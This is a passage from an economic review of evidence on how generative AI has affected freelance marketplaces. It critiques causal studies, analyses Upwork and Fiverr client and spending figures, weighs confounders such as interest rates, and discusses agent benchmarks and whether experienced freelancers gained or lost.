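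Under either definition, Stevens ranks businesses by their freelance spending and then measures the fall in that same spending. If AI had no effect and a weak economy led every business to halve its freelance spending, a business that had spent 30% of its money on freelancers would lose 15 percentage points, while one that had spent 1% would lose half a point. The regression would show an extra fall of 14.5 points among the exposed businesses, close to the published estimate. Some businesses will also have ranked high because of one large project in the spring of 2022, and their share would then fall through reversion to the mean.

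Businesses in the highest group may already have been cutting back on freelancers before ChatGPT. Their freelance share was significantly larger in the last quarter of 2021 than in the first half of 2022, and a one-off project in the spring would have produced the opposite pattern. Stevens acknowledges this but replies that the later fall was much larger and lasted.

The study also wrongly dates ChatGPT's launch to October 2022 instead of 30 November, and its regression starts the "after" period in July. This hardly affects the results for 2025, but it makes the earlier decline harder to investigate, because the records start only in mid-2021 and the "after" period includes one of the few quarters before the launch.

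### Costs missing from the three cents

The 0.8 points measure only how much more the most exposed businesses spent on AI than the least exposed ones. Suppose neither group paid for AI in 2022, and in 2025 the least exposed businesses spend 2% of their money on it and the most exposed spend 2.8%. The study would count only the 0.8-point difference, or $0.05 for each $1 cut from freelancers. Counting all of the most exposed businesses' AI spending would give $0.19. The lower figure is right only if the other 2% paid for things freelancers never did.

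Staff time could matter more. Suppose a shop used to pay a freelancer $1,000 for product descriptions and now pays $30 for AI. If an employee who costs $50 an hour spends ten hours writing instructions and checking the results, the descriptions cost $530, so the shop saves 47% rather than 97%. Stevens notes that the records may miss costs like these, including additional engineers and the computing needed to run AI systems. The records also miss free chatbot accounts, which can still replace a freelancer.

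The calculation also assumes that AI took over the freelancers' work. In 2022, a software start-up might have hired freelancers to build its first app. By 2025, it might employ its own programmers and pay for AI tools to help them. Its freelance share would fall and its AI share would rise, even though employees had replaced the freelancers. Start-ups like this may be common among businesses that spend heavily on both freelance sites and AI. That would produce the link between freelance and AI spending even if AI had replaced no freelancers.

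The study is therefore better evidence that many businesses stopped using freelance marketplaces than it is that AI replaced freelancers' work at a particular price. The payment records also don't show what the freelancers did or how experienced they were.

### Upwork's spending falls in 2026

Upwork, one of the seven sites in Ramp's records, reported that clients spent $1,018 million in the third quarter of 2025, 2% more than a year earlier (Upwork, 2025), even though Ramp's customers had by then been cutting their marketplace spending for about a year. Upwork's total includes clients who joined after 2022, so it can hold steady even if many earlier clients leave. Ramp's customers may also have been quicker than others to cut back.

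Early in 2026, Upwork forecast that client spending would keep growing, by 4% to 6% that year. But Upwork (2026) reported client spending of $914 million for the third quarter, a fall of 10%.

| Upwork, third quarter | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client spending in the quarter | $998 million | $1,018 million | $914 million |
| Active clients | 855,000 | 794,000 | about 690,000 to 730,000 (estimate) |
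| Annual spending per active client | about $4,800 | $5,036 | $5,418 |

The 2026 estimate of active clients is the past year's spending divided by spending per client. If quarterly spending in the first half of 2026 was between the $914 million of the third quarter and the roughly $1,020 million of late 2025, Upwork lost 8% to 13% of its active clients in a year.

Spending on what Upwork calls "AI-skilled talent" rose by 55% to $112 million, so it must have been about $72 million a year earlier. Subtracting it from the total shows what happened to everything else:

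| Third-quarter client spending | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-skilled freelancers | $72 million | $112 million | +55% |
| All other freelancers | $945 million | $802 million | −15% |
| Total | $1,018 million | $914 million | −10% |

Spending on AI-skilled freelancers grew by $40 million while other spending fell by $143 million, so the growth offset a little over a quarter of the loss. But the "AI-skilled" label can cover ordinary jobs, so some of the growth may come from freelancers who just added AI skills to their profiles. If all $40 million did, spending on the original group of other freelancers, which made up most of the market, would still have fallen by 11%, instead of 15%. The spending figures also don't show whether AI work pays more than other work.

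Average spending per contract rose by 9%, and Upwork says that contracts of $100,000 or more increased by 7%. If total spending fell by 10% at the same time, the number of contracts must have fallen by about 17%. A freelancer looking for work would probably notice this more than the fall in spending.

Upwork presents the 8% rise in spending per client as a sign of growing engagement with existing clients and a move toward higher-value work. The average could also have risen because low-spending clients left. If 80,000 of the 794,000 clients left, and they had spent an average of $1,600 a year, average spending among the rest would be about $5,420, almost exactly the 2026 figure, even if none of them spent more. Some clients probably did increase their spending, but the average alone can't show how many.

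### Fiverr loses a quarter of its buyers

Fiverr has many more customers than Upwork, but they spend much less, and their number has fallen more steeply. Fiverr (2025) reported 3.3 million annual active buyers in the third quarter of 2025. A year later there were 2.4 million, a fall of 25.8%, according to *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Edgeman, 2026).

| Fiverr, third quarter | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
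|---|---|---|---|
| Annual active buyers | 3.7 million | 3.3 million | 2.4 million |
| Annual spending per buyer | $295 | $330 | $373 |
| Marketplace revenue in the quarter | $75.1 million | $73.6 million | $55.4 million |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the total buyers spent over the year, which was about $1.10 billion in 2024, $1.09 billion in 2025 and $910 million in 2026. Spending held almost steady from 2024 to 2025 because the remaining buyers spent more on average, but it fell by 16% from 2025 to 2026.

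Annual totals are slow to show recent changes because most of the year came before the latest quarter. In that quarter, Fiverr's marketplace revenue, the fees it collects on orders, fell by 24.7%. Fiverr kept about 28% of what buyers spent in both years, so their spending must have fallen by roughly the same percentage. Fiverr's total revenue fell by only 15.8% because it also includes services, such as software for online shops, that buyers of freelance work may never use.

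As on Upwork, average spending per customer can rise without individual customers spending more. Fiverr had about 850,000 fewer buyers than a year earlier. If the buyers who left had spent an average of $206 each, their departure alone would have raised the average from $330 to $373.

Larger projects are a growing share of Fiverr's business, but still too small a share to offset the fall in spending on smaller orders. Edgeman reports that projects worth at least $1,000 made up 16% of the value of completed orders over the past year, and that those in programming and in design grew by about 15%, faster than in any other category. That share of $910 million is about $146 million. Spending on smaller orders would have fallen by about 19% if projects of this size had not grown at all, and by about 20% if all of them had grown by 15%.

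### Lost search traffic

Upwork's managers blamed the decline in active clients on AI's effect on simple work and a loss of visitors from search engines, according to StockStory's *5 Insightful Analyst Questions From Upwork's Q2 Earnings Call* (2026). Fiverr blames the same two causes, and its finance chief cited a shrinking number of small orders and changes in search. Neither company said in these explanations how much each cause contributed.

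Fiverr's lost traffic is partly an effect of AI, but it does not always mean that demand for freelancers has fallen. A bakery owner who needed a logo might once have searched the web for a designer and clicked on a link to Fiverr. Now the owner may ask an AI assistant instead. Fiverr loses a visitor whether the assistant draws the logo or recommends a local designer, but in the second case a designer still gets the job.

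Fiverr's chief executive, Micha Kaufman, emphasizes the first possibility. "It is not a talent problem. It is a funnel problem," he told investors, referring to the path from hearing about a site to placing an order. He added that companies can rebuild this funnel. Fiverr has good reason to prefer this explanation, because investors will worry less about a marketplace that needs new visitors than about one whose customers no longer need its services.

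Comparing new and returning clients could help show whether lost search traffic or AI replacing freelancers' work is the main cause of the decline. Returning clients don't need a search engine to find Upwork or Fiverr. If lost traffic were the main cause, the number of first-time buyers would fall while returning buyers kept ordering at about the usual rate. If AI were replacing the work, returning buyers should also order less. The totals for clients and spending combine the two groups, so they can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

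The size of the lost orders also doesn't show whether clients switched to AI or fewer of them arrived through web search. Small jobs are the easiest for clients to do with AI, but the people who buy them may also be the most likely to arrive through a web search. A large company with a long contract and its own account manager would be less affected by either change.

A loss of search traffic is a less convincing explanation for the earliest losses. Demirci and colleagues found that job posts for writing fell by about 30% relative to other work within eight months of ChatGPT's launch, but a general loss of visitors should have affected data entry and video editing too. Lost search traffic could still help explain why spending on both sites fell so sharply in 2026 after holding steady the year before.

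Upwork and Fiverr are trying to make up for lost traffic by reaching clients through AI assistants. Clients can now find freelancers on either site from ChatGPT or Claude, and Upwork lets AI agents draft job posts and look for workers. Fiverr's sales to first-time buyers who came through AI tools grew by about 64% in a single quarter. Kaufman says these channels bring fewer visitors, but those visitors have a clearer idea of what they want. The channels have not yet replaced the lost traffic, and Fiverr expects the pressure to continue into 2027.

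### Choosing larger clients

Some of the change was deliberate, as both marketplaces had been moving toward larger projects before spending on them fell. On Fiverr, spending on transactions over $1,000 grew by 22.8% in 2025, which the company describes as part of a move toward "high-value work". Upwork describes its approach to small and medium-sized businesses as "quality over quantity". Its Business Plus plan for those clients accounted for 8% of spending in the third quarter of 2026, after growing by 132% in a year. But 60% of the clients active on the plan had made their first Upwork purchase outside it, so part of that growth came from existing clients rather than new demand.

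Upwork has also expanded beyond freelance work. Its subsidiary Lifted, which serves large companies, can employ workers on a client's behalf, and it has grown partly by buying other businesses. So when large clients spend more through Upwork, that doesn't necessarily mean more work for independent freelancers.

Both companies have spent less on attracting customers. In the first nine months of 2025, Upwork spent $107 million on sales and marketing, 24% less than a year earlier. Fiverr's operating costs fell in the third quarter of 2026, and some of the largest savings were in sales and marketing. The cuts may have been a sensible response to weaker demand or the rising cost of finding customers, but they probably also reduced the number of new clients. Part of the decline in 2026 may therefore be a result of the companies' own decisions, even if AI was one of the reasons for them.

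## Other causes and weaknesses in the evidence

Marketing cuts at Upwork and Fiverr probably reduced the work available to freelancers in 2025 and 2026. Other causes may explain part of the earlier losses that researchers attribute to ChatGPT, since the economy weakened in the same year that ChatGPT appeared. Many of the studies also share weaknesses in how they choose comparison groups, label skills and follow people. Some of these exaggerate the effect of AI, and others understate it.

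### Interest rates, layoffs and the end of the boom

In 2022 the pandemic boom in online hiring faded, the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, and technology companies cut staff. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts on 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT's launch. Difference-in-differences would remove the effect of this downturn if it had reduced all freelancers' work by the same share. If it reduced AI-exposed work more, the estimate of AI's effect is too large. For example, a start-up short of cash might stop ordering blog articles and new app features but still need someone to enter its invoices.

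Iscenko and Curto Millet (*Looking for the Ladder*, 2026) argue that something like this happened in ordinary American employment. They sorted occupations into fifths using the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. Job postings in the most exposed fifth peaked in March and April 2022, just as interest rates started to rise, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. About 38% of workers in that fifth, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth, were in information, finance, and professional and technical services, which are sensitive to borrowing costs. Postings for exposed occupations had also dropped more than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason. Both authors are economists at Google, which has an interest in showing that AI isn't destroying jobs.

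Their argument about interest rates could apply to freelancing, since start-ups and technology companies also hire freelancers. But higher rates should have opened a gap between exposed and other work from the spring of 2022. Demirci and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Teutloff and colleagues all found no clear gap until after ChatGPT's launch, so interest rates do not explain the sudden drop in writing posts well.

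Changes in the economy are a bigger problem for the evidence on image models. Hui and colleagues start their "after" period for design work in April 2022, one month after the first interest rate rise. That date coincides with the turn in the wider job market, so it is less useful as a second date for evidence against a shared cause. If clients cut their advertising budgets when money became tighter, designers would have lost orders even without DALL-E 2.

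Iscenko and Curto Millet also argue that companies could not have replaced junior staff with AI within months of ChatGPT's launch. ChatGPT Enterprise, a version with data protection for businesses, came out only in August 2023. This objection applies much less to freelancing, because a bakery owner could try ChatGPT one evening and decide not to post a translation job the next morning.

Changes on the marketplaces themselves are harder to check. Freelancer.com introduced its letter-writing tool in April 2023, in the middle of the "after" period of several studies. Bidding rules can also affect pay. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* simulated a market in which bidders undercut one another more when they could see earlier winning prices, and it cites research that found lower wages under open bidding on real sites. A new rule that affected every job equally would not distort the comparison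 between types of job, but a minimum fee would affect cheap writing jobs more than large engineering projects.

Demirci, Teutloff, Liu and Qiao and their colleagues all studied marketplaces they don't name, so outsiders can't look up what changed there and when. But writing or translation lost work in all of these studies and on Upwork, which a fee change on one site can't explain. A shock to a few very popular kinds of work doesn't seem to explain the results of Liu and colleagues either, because the fall in posts stayed at 0.22 log points when they dropped the largest 1% of their job groups.

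### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

Demand for exposed work can also fall among employers that don't use AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) investigated this in Denmark by surveying 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in eleven exposed occupations that included journalism, marketing and software development. They linked the answers to monthly government records of earnings and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the tools arrived.

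Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates ruled out effects larger than 2%. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

The decline among young Danes would have looked like an effect of AI if judged by exposure scores alone. Most of the freelance studies are open to the same error because they measure how exposed a job is to AI but not whether the client used it.

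The earnings result applies less well to freelancers. A Danish employee who uses a chatbot keeps the same job and salary, at least until the next pay negotiation, but a freelance translator can lose income as soon as a client starts using one, whether or not the translator does. An equivalent study of freelancing would compare clients who use AI with clients who don't.

The workplace comparison is also between heavier and lighter chatbot use, because about 40% of workers had used chatbots for work even where employers offered no encouragement, tools or training. The records end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much work by themselves.

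The Danish results also fit Teutloff and colleagues' suggestion that employees with chatbots took over freelancers' work. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks. The survey didn't record who used to do those tasks, but if freelancers had done some of them, employees' pay and hours could stay the same while demand for freelancers fell.

### Comparison groups that AI also changed

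A comparison group should show what would have happened without AI. If AI also takes work from that group, the estimated loss is too small. Suppose writing and design would each have had 100 job posts a week without AI. ChatGPT reduces writing posts to 80, and image tools reduce design posts to 90. Writing has lost 20% of its posts, but a study that uses design as the comparison group would estimate a loss of only about 11%.

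AI can also add work to the comparison group. If people use ChatGPT to plan a new business and then order a logo, design posts might rise to 110. Writing posts would then seem to have fallen by 27%.

Freelancers who change fields also complicate studies of jobs or earnings per person. Suppose 100 writers and 100 video editors each do 10 jobs a year, and ChatGPT takes 200 of the 1,000 writing jobs. If some writers become video editors while the number of editing jobs stays at 1,000, the average editor gets fewer jobs even though demand for editing hasn't changed.

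| Writers who switch to video | Jobs per remaining writer | Jobs per video editor | Writers relative to editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | −20% |
| 10 | 8.9 | 9.1 | −2% |
| 20 | 10.0 | 8.3 | +20% |

Clients have cut writing jobs by a fifth in every row of the table. But when 20 writers switch to editing, each remaining writer has as many jobs as before and each editor has fewer, so ChatGPT appears to have helped writers when they are compared with editors.

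Studies of job posts largely avoid this problem because clients write the posts. Hui and colleagues reduce it by comparing writers with nearly all other freelancers. If the 20 writers had spread out among 1,000 people instead of 100, each of those people would have lost only about 2% of their jobs. Qiao and colleagues use a narrower comparison group, construction designers, but few translators could easily move into that work.

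Researchers can account for image tools by leaving out the fields those tools affect. Teutloff and colleagues left out graphic design, and their estimate barely changed. Demirci and colleagues tried several comparison groups and found falls of 21% to 31%, which suggests that the choice of group affects the size of the estimated loss more than its direction.

### Labels assigned after the launch

Teutloff and colleagues used GPT-4o to help label skills as substitutable or complementary after ChatGPT had been in use for some time. By then there were many reports online that translators and copywriters were losing work. If these reports influenced how the researchers or GPT-4o labeled skills such as translation, the labels partly reflect the losses they are used to explain, and the estimated effect is too large. The team's test of shuffling the labels at random can't detect this problem, because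 it checks only whether the labels are related to the losses, and labels based on the losses would be.

Ordinary classification mistakes instead make the estimated fall too small. If 3 of the 12 clusters classified as substitutable really belonged with unaffected skills, a true fall of 0.28 log points would appear as 0.21.

Liu and colleagues, like Siddiq and Zhang, use scores that someone else produced from older job descriptions, so they could not choose labels to fit their own results. This is only a partial remedy, and the scores do not separate work that AI replaces from work that it speeds up.

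Jobs can also change while their labels stay the same. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to score the tasks in 9.4 million American job postings from January 2021 to June 2025. Average exposure rose until early 2022, declined through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, 52% of the decline came from a shift in hiring away from exposed kinds of jobs, and 39% came from changes in the tasks within similar jobs. (The remainder came from the two together.)

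Freelance posts can change even faster, because clients write a new one for each job. A client who used to order ten blog articles may now post a job for editing ten AI drafts. A study of skills would correctly record less demand for blog writing, but it would exaggerate the loss to writers if the same person got the editing job.

### Jobs that leave the marketplace

A fall in job posts can overstate the loss of freelance work because many of the missing posts would never have led to a hire. It can also understate the loss if clients who still post become less likely to hire anyone. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), which covers ordinary employment, reports that job postings are leading to fewer hires. If the same is true of writing jobs on freelance sites, hires have fallen by a larger percentage than posts.

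Counting contracts avoids that problem but misses jobs that clients and freelancers arrange privately. Once they know each other, both have a reason to leave the site, because it takes a share of the payment. Suppose clients order 100 writing jobs a month, 80 through a marketplace and 20 directly. If 10 more jobs move off the site, the marketplace will record 12.5% fewer jobs, even though the total is still 100.

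Private deals between clients and freelancers distort the comparison only if they become more common in work exposed to AI than in other work. There is no obvious reason for that shift to have started in December 2022, so private deals are a weak explanation for the early losses, though they could matter more over several years. Ramp's figures for freelance spending can't show whether the shift happened, because they cover payments to seven marketplaces but not to individual freelancers.

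Freelancers really do lose the jobs that clients bring in-house, but contracts and spending records can't show whether AI was the reason.

### Clients and freelancers who disappear

The samples in two studies, one by Hui and colleagues and one by Siddiq and Zhang, leave out freelancers who had closed their accounts. People without clients have the least reason to keep a profile, so the average loss was probably larger than these samples show.

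The study of Ramp's customers follows a fixed set of clients. This can overstate a fall in demand, because it counts the clients who leave but not the new ones.

Job postings can fall because individual clients hire less or because the mix of clients changes. To separate these causes, the Dallas Fed used ordinary job postings in Texas to compare companies that appeared in the data throughout the period with all companies. It measured the continuing companies' exposure to AI by the jobs they had posted before ChatGPT. The more exposed ones reduced their postings by 5–6% by mid-2024 and by 8–9% by early 2026. These figures were statistically indistinguishable from the fall across all companies, so company closures and new companies with fewer staff don't seem to explain most of the decline.

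Freelance marketplaces could make the same comparison. They need it more because their clients come and go more easily; Fiverr, for example, lost a quarter of its buyers in a year.

### Weak tests of earlier trends

Nearly all the freelance studies rely on a test that found no significant difference between AI-exposed and other work before the launch. The two may really have moved together, or the data may have been too noisy to show a difference.

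Demirci and colleagues had about 17 months of data before ChatGPT and 8 months after it. If exposed posts had already been falling by 1% a month relative to other posts, for reasons unrelated to AI, that trend alone would create an apparent fall of about 12%, because the midpoints of the two periods are 12.5 months apart. If the estimate of the monthly trend had a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, a standard test would fail to detect the trend about six times out of ten.

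An existing trend could explain the whole 21% fall in that study only if exposed posts had been declining by almost 2% a month relative to the comparison group. They would then have fallen about 27% behind by the launch. In the event-study plot, the gap stayed close to its starting level before the launch, so a trend that strong is very unlikely. A weaker trend could still explain part of the fall.

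Researchers can make tests of earlier trends look more convincing than they are by choosing groups that pass them. Demirci and colleagues dropped fields whose earlier trends had diverged from the comparison group's, and Qiao and colleagues chose construction design partly because its trend matched. This is sensible, but some fields' trends match by chance and may stop matching after the launch.

The main causal studies also start in 2021 or later, when the pandemic was still affecting online hiring. Records from 2015 onward would show how much the gap between demand for writing and demand for data entry usually changes over two years without ChatGPT. If it often changed by 10%, a fall of 21% would be weaker evidence of ChatGPT's effect than the published margin of error suggests.

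### One launch date for tools that kept improving

Most of the causal estimates compare the period before ChatGPT with one ending in 2023. They measure the average effect of the tools available then, and several combine the effects of the original ChatGPT and GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, so their percentages are a poor guide to how AI agents affect demand in 2026.

The Remote Labor Index measures how much the tools have improved at freelance work. Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, built it from 240 projects supplied by experienced Upwork freelancers. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent, a model that can operate software and carry out a series of steps, gets the client's instructions and files. Human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would accept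 the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index launched. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the top score reached 15.8% in under eight months. The later scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a page about a model released in November 2026.

| AI agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
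|---|---|
| Best agent at the index's launch | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Part of the early rise came from better test conditions. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. Fable 5 could spend $150 and take up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticized its work until it was good enough or the money ran out. The $150 limit is not far below the median project price of $200, and a client would also have to pay for failed attempts.

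A score of 41% doesn't mean that clients no longer need freelancers for 41% of jobs. The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and the index excludes work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work that takes a long time to judge, such as search engine optimization. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that high scores would not imply that AI can do a whole occupation, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas a bakery owner, for example, may need a designer's help to work out what to ask for.

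The index also raises doubts about comparison groups that were reasonable in 2023, because its projects include audio, video and architecture. Demirci and colleagues compared writing with audio and video work, Qiao and colleagues used construction designers, and Siddiq and Zhang treated audio production as unexposed up to 2026. The agents available at the index's launch were weak, but some of their few successes were with sound effects and separating vocals from music. If AI has since taken audio work from freelancers, Siddiq and Zhang's estimates for translation in the last year are too small.

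Job length may also have become a worse guide to which work is at risk. Teutloff and colleagues found that losses in 2023 were concentrated in the shortest jobs, but on the index, agents were no less successful at jobs that had taken professionals longer. Current models can write code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they are poor at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

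Researchers can use later launch dates to study newer tools. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) uses the release of Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent from Anthropic. It measures a public company's exposure by how its share price moved with weekly use of AI agents. Over the six months after the release, growth in job postings was 4.73% lower for each standard deviation of exposure. The difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs. After accounting for agents, the study found no significant link between general AI use and postings.

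These postings are for employees of public companies, so the percentage doesn't apply to freelancers. Share prices are also an indirect measure of exposure, because news about the technology sector could affect both a company's shares and its hiring. But the difference between agents and AI in general is a good reason for researchers studying freelancers to stop treating everything since November 2022 as one event.

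### Experiments and linked records

The most convincing evidence would come from giving clients the same tool at different times. An AI company could offer 5,000 randomly chosen marketplace clients a free subscription for six months, and make the same offer to another 5,000 afterward. During the first six months, interest rates, site rules and the end of the pandemic boom would affect both groups equally, so a clear difference in their contracts and spending would show the effect of the offer.

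Even this experiment could miss part of the effect. If writers who lost work from the first group submitted lower bids for jobs from the second, both groups would pay less and the comparison would show no difference in price. Offering the tool to whole countries at different times would capture more of the effect on prices, but a precise answer would require many countries, and freelancers would still compete across borders.

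Translation allows something similar without an experiment, because AI models don't become good at every language at once. Suppose a new model is much better than the last one at Hebrew but no better at Spanish. If Hebrew translation jobs then fell while Spanish ones held steady, a general slump could not explain the difference. The Remote Labor Index is too small for a similar comparison between fields. Its main test has 230 projects, or about ten per category, so one more success would raise a typical category's score by ten percentage points.

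Linking clients' ChatGPT and Upwork records would help show what they do instead of hiring freelancers. OpenAI and Upwork jointly compared the kinds of work in ChatGPT conversations with those in job posts, but the conversations and posts came from separate samples. With clients' permission, the companies could check whether a business that starts writing product descriptions with ChatGPT stops ordering them from freelancers. The timing alone would not prove that ChatGPT was the reason, since a business may turn to a chatbot because it can no longer afford freelancers. Linking the records to randomly timed offers would separate ChatGPT's effect from that of a shrinking budget.

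Researchers could use tax records to follow the freelancers themselves, as Humlum and Vestergaard did for employees. Such records could include income from private clients and wages from a new job, so they would show whether a translator who disappeared from Upwork had lost the income, kept the clients privately or changed occupation.

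## Whether experienced freelancers gained or lost

No study has tracked freelancers' income from all sources, so the evidence on whether experienced freelancers gained or lost comes from the marketplaces. There is no sign in this evidence that experience protected writers and translators. In programming, a good track record seems to have become more useful for getting hired, but there is little evidence that experienced programmers got more work.

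### The findings side by side

| Study | Who counts as experienced | Work covered | Measure | Period | Result for the experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teutloff and colleagues | Client asks for a "veteran" | Complementary skills | Job posts | January 2021 to September 2023 | Posts rose, but no faster than posts for novices |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Client asks for a "veteran" | Substitutable skills | Job posts | January 2021 to September 2023 | No clear difference from novices |
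| Hui and colleagues | Badge, past earnings, hourly rate and three other measures | Writing, design | Jobs and earnings | January 2022 to April 2023 | Lost work, possibly more than others |
| Qiao and colleagues | More past jobs than the median | Translation | Jobs and earnings | May 2022 to October 2023 | Lost work, possibly more than others |
| Qiao and colleagues | More past jobs than the median | Web development | Jobs and earnings | May 2022 to October 2023 | Gained about as much as others |
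| Siddiq and Zhang | Strong profile, high hourly rate | Mainly translation and writing | Contracts | Early 2021 to early 2026 | Lead over others probably shrank |
| Galdin and Silbert | High reputation score | Small coding jobs | Who gets hired | January 2021 to July 2024 | Reputation counted for more |
| Cui and colleagues | High reputation score | Internet marketing, PHP | Callbacks and job offers | January to September 2023 | Counted for more in callbacks, not in offers |
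| 虎嗅网 | Client asks for more than entry level | All Upwork work | Job posts | First half of 2026 | Posts fell less than entry-level posts |
| Ovcharenko | Client asks for an expert | All Upwork work | Job posts | First to second quarter of 2026 | Posts fell more than entry-level posts |

(Liu and colleagues and Yiu and colleagues studied which freelancers changed fields, which is a different question.)

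The results disagree partly because they cover different skills. In writing and translation, three teams using different definitions of experience found that experienced freelancers did no better than the rest. The results in which experienced freelancers did better come mostly from coding jobs.

A freelancer who counts as experienced under one definition may also not count under another. One translator may have done 400 small jobs on the site at $12 an hour, while another translated for courts for 20 years, joined last month and charges $80 an hour. The first is experienced if a study goes by the number of past jobs, and the second if it goes by hourly rate. If clients switch to cheaper translators, the first gains work and the second loses it, so two studies of the same site could reach opposite conclusions about whether experienced freelancers gained or lost.

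Demand for experienced freelancers can also rise while each of them gets less work, if their number grows faster than demand. Posts for experienced freelancers in complementary skills rose by 14% after ChatGPT's launch. If, for example, monthly posts rose from 100 to 114 while the number of these freelancers rose from 50 to 70, the average would fall from 2 posts each to about 1.6.

A good reputation can give freelancers a larger advantage over other applicants without winning them more jobs. In Galdin and Silbert's data, applications per coding job rose from 29 to 63, so the average applicant's chance of winning fell by more than half, unless a larger share of jobs ended in a hire. A programmer who used to have three times the average chance would need about six and a half times the average to win the same share of applications as before.

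The share of job posts seeking experienced freelancers can grow even as the number of those posts falls. In the figures cited by 虎嗅网, entry-level posts on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, while all posts fell by 19.1%. If entry-level posts made up 9% of the total before the decline, the share asking for more experience rose from 91% to 92%, but the number of those posts fell by about 18%.

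These differences don't show whether experienced writers and translators lost a larger share of their work than others. The studies that found larger losses for experienced freelancers used scales on which the same percentage loss looks bigger for people with more work.

### Two opposite effects on the value of experience

AI can narrow the gap between what beginners and experts produce. Teutloff and colleagues cite two experiments in which less experienced workers benefited most: Noy and Zhang's on professional writing, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's on customer support. In the customer support experiment, AI had a negligible effect on skilled, experienced agents.

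In a hypothetical example, a client values a beginner's translation at $60 and an expert's at $100. The beginner charges $40, which leaves the client $20 better off, so the expert can charge up to $80 before the beginner becomes the better deal. AI then raises those values to $90 and $105. If the beginner still charges $40, the expert can now charge only $55, even though the expert's work has improved.

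Beginners don't necessarily gain from this. If the client can get a translation worth $85 from ChatGPT for free, the beginner's version is worth only $5 more and the expert's $20 more. Few people would translate a website for either amount. The experiments may overlook this because they start after someone has decided that a person will do the work. A client can get AI output without hiring anyone, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that some of the beginners' gains may come from "passive pasting", in which people hand in that output unchanged.

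The gap between low-skilled and high-skilled workers may also narrow less in complex tasks. More than 70% of the experiments in that review used simple, well-defined tasks, and the evidence from complex tasks is mixed on which group benefits more.

AI has the opposite effect when it takes over the simple tasks and leaves the difficult ones. Suppose an online shop needs 30 hours of routine coding, which a beginner does for $20 an hour, and 10 hours of connecting the payment and stock systems, which an expert does for $60 an hour. The shop costs $1,200, half of which goes to the expert. If AI does the routine coding for free, the price falls to $600, all of which goes to the expert.

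The expert's share of the spending has doubled, but the expert still earns $600 per shop. Experts gain only if the lower price attracts more orders. If clients order 50% more shops, they need 50% more hours of expert work, and experts may be able to raise their rates because beginners can't do that work. An expert who used to do all 40 hours is worse off, because each shop now takes only 10 hours of their time, and they would need four times as many orders to stay fully booked.

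### Autor and Thompson's account of expertise

Both effects appear in a theory of automation by the economists Autor and Thompson (2025). In *Expertise*, they argue that automation's effect on workers depends on which tasks it removes, as well as how many. They define expertise as the ability to do tasks that other people can't do without training.

Their main example is two office jobs that computers changed between 1980 and 2018:

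| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Work that computers took over | Basic bookkeeping | Tracking and pricing stock |
| Work that remained | Solving problems in the accounts | Counting and stocking |
| Change in real hourly pay | +39% | −13% |
| Change in number employed | −32% | +175% |

Automation took over accounting clerks' simpler tasks. Fewer people were qualified for what remained, so pay rose and employment fell. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, so more people could do the job, and employment rose while pay fell. In both cases, the theory predicts that pay and employment, relative to the average for the economy, move in opposite directions, whereas both would fall if automation only reduced demand for workers.

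This pattern appeared in a study of 303 American occupations, which measured expertise by how specialized the words in each task description were. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), an essay on what the theory implies for AI, reports that wages rose by 18% when an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation.

The theory depends on two assumptions that may not hold for freelancers. One is that every worker in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that people still perform in it. The other is that when automation makes the work cheaper, clients buy so much more that their total spending on it rises. In the online shop example, halving the price would have to more than double the number of orders. The authors acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks could also have fallen because the remaining clerks became productive enough to meet all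 the demand.

### Translation, web development and machine learning

ChatGPT took over producing the text, which is the expert part of translation. Under the theory, pay should fall and more people should do the work. Earnings did fall, and experience did not visibly protect translators. But clients also posted fewer translation jobs, which is easier to explain by clients doing the work themselves than by competition from new translators. Translation therefore fits the example in which ChatGPT's free version is almost good enough.

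The work that remains for translators is often correcting a machine's draft, known as post-editing. In *From Producing to Validating*, Rajpal (2026) argues that clients pay less for this than for a new translation, even though finding errors in fluent text can take more care than translating from scratch. If so, clients still need translators' expertise but pay less for it. This is a position paper that relies partly on interviews Rajpal has yet to publish, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

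Autor and Thompson predict that senior software engineers will gain because AI does their routine coding and leaves them more time for design and difficult problems. They expect junior engineers' pay to fall because routine coding is the expert part of a junior engineer's job, although more people may enter the field.

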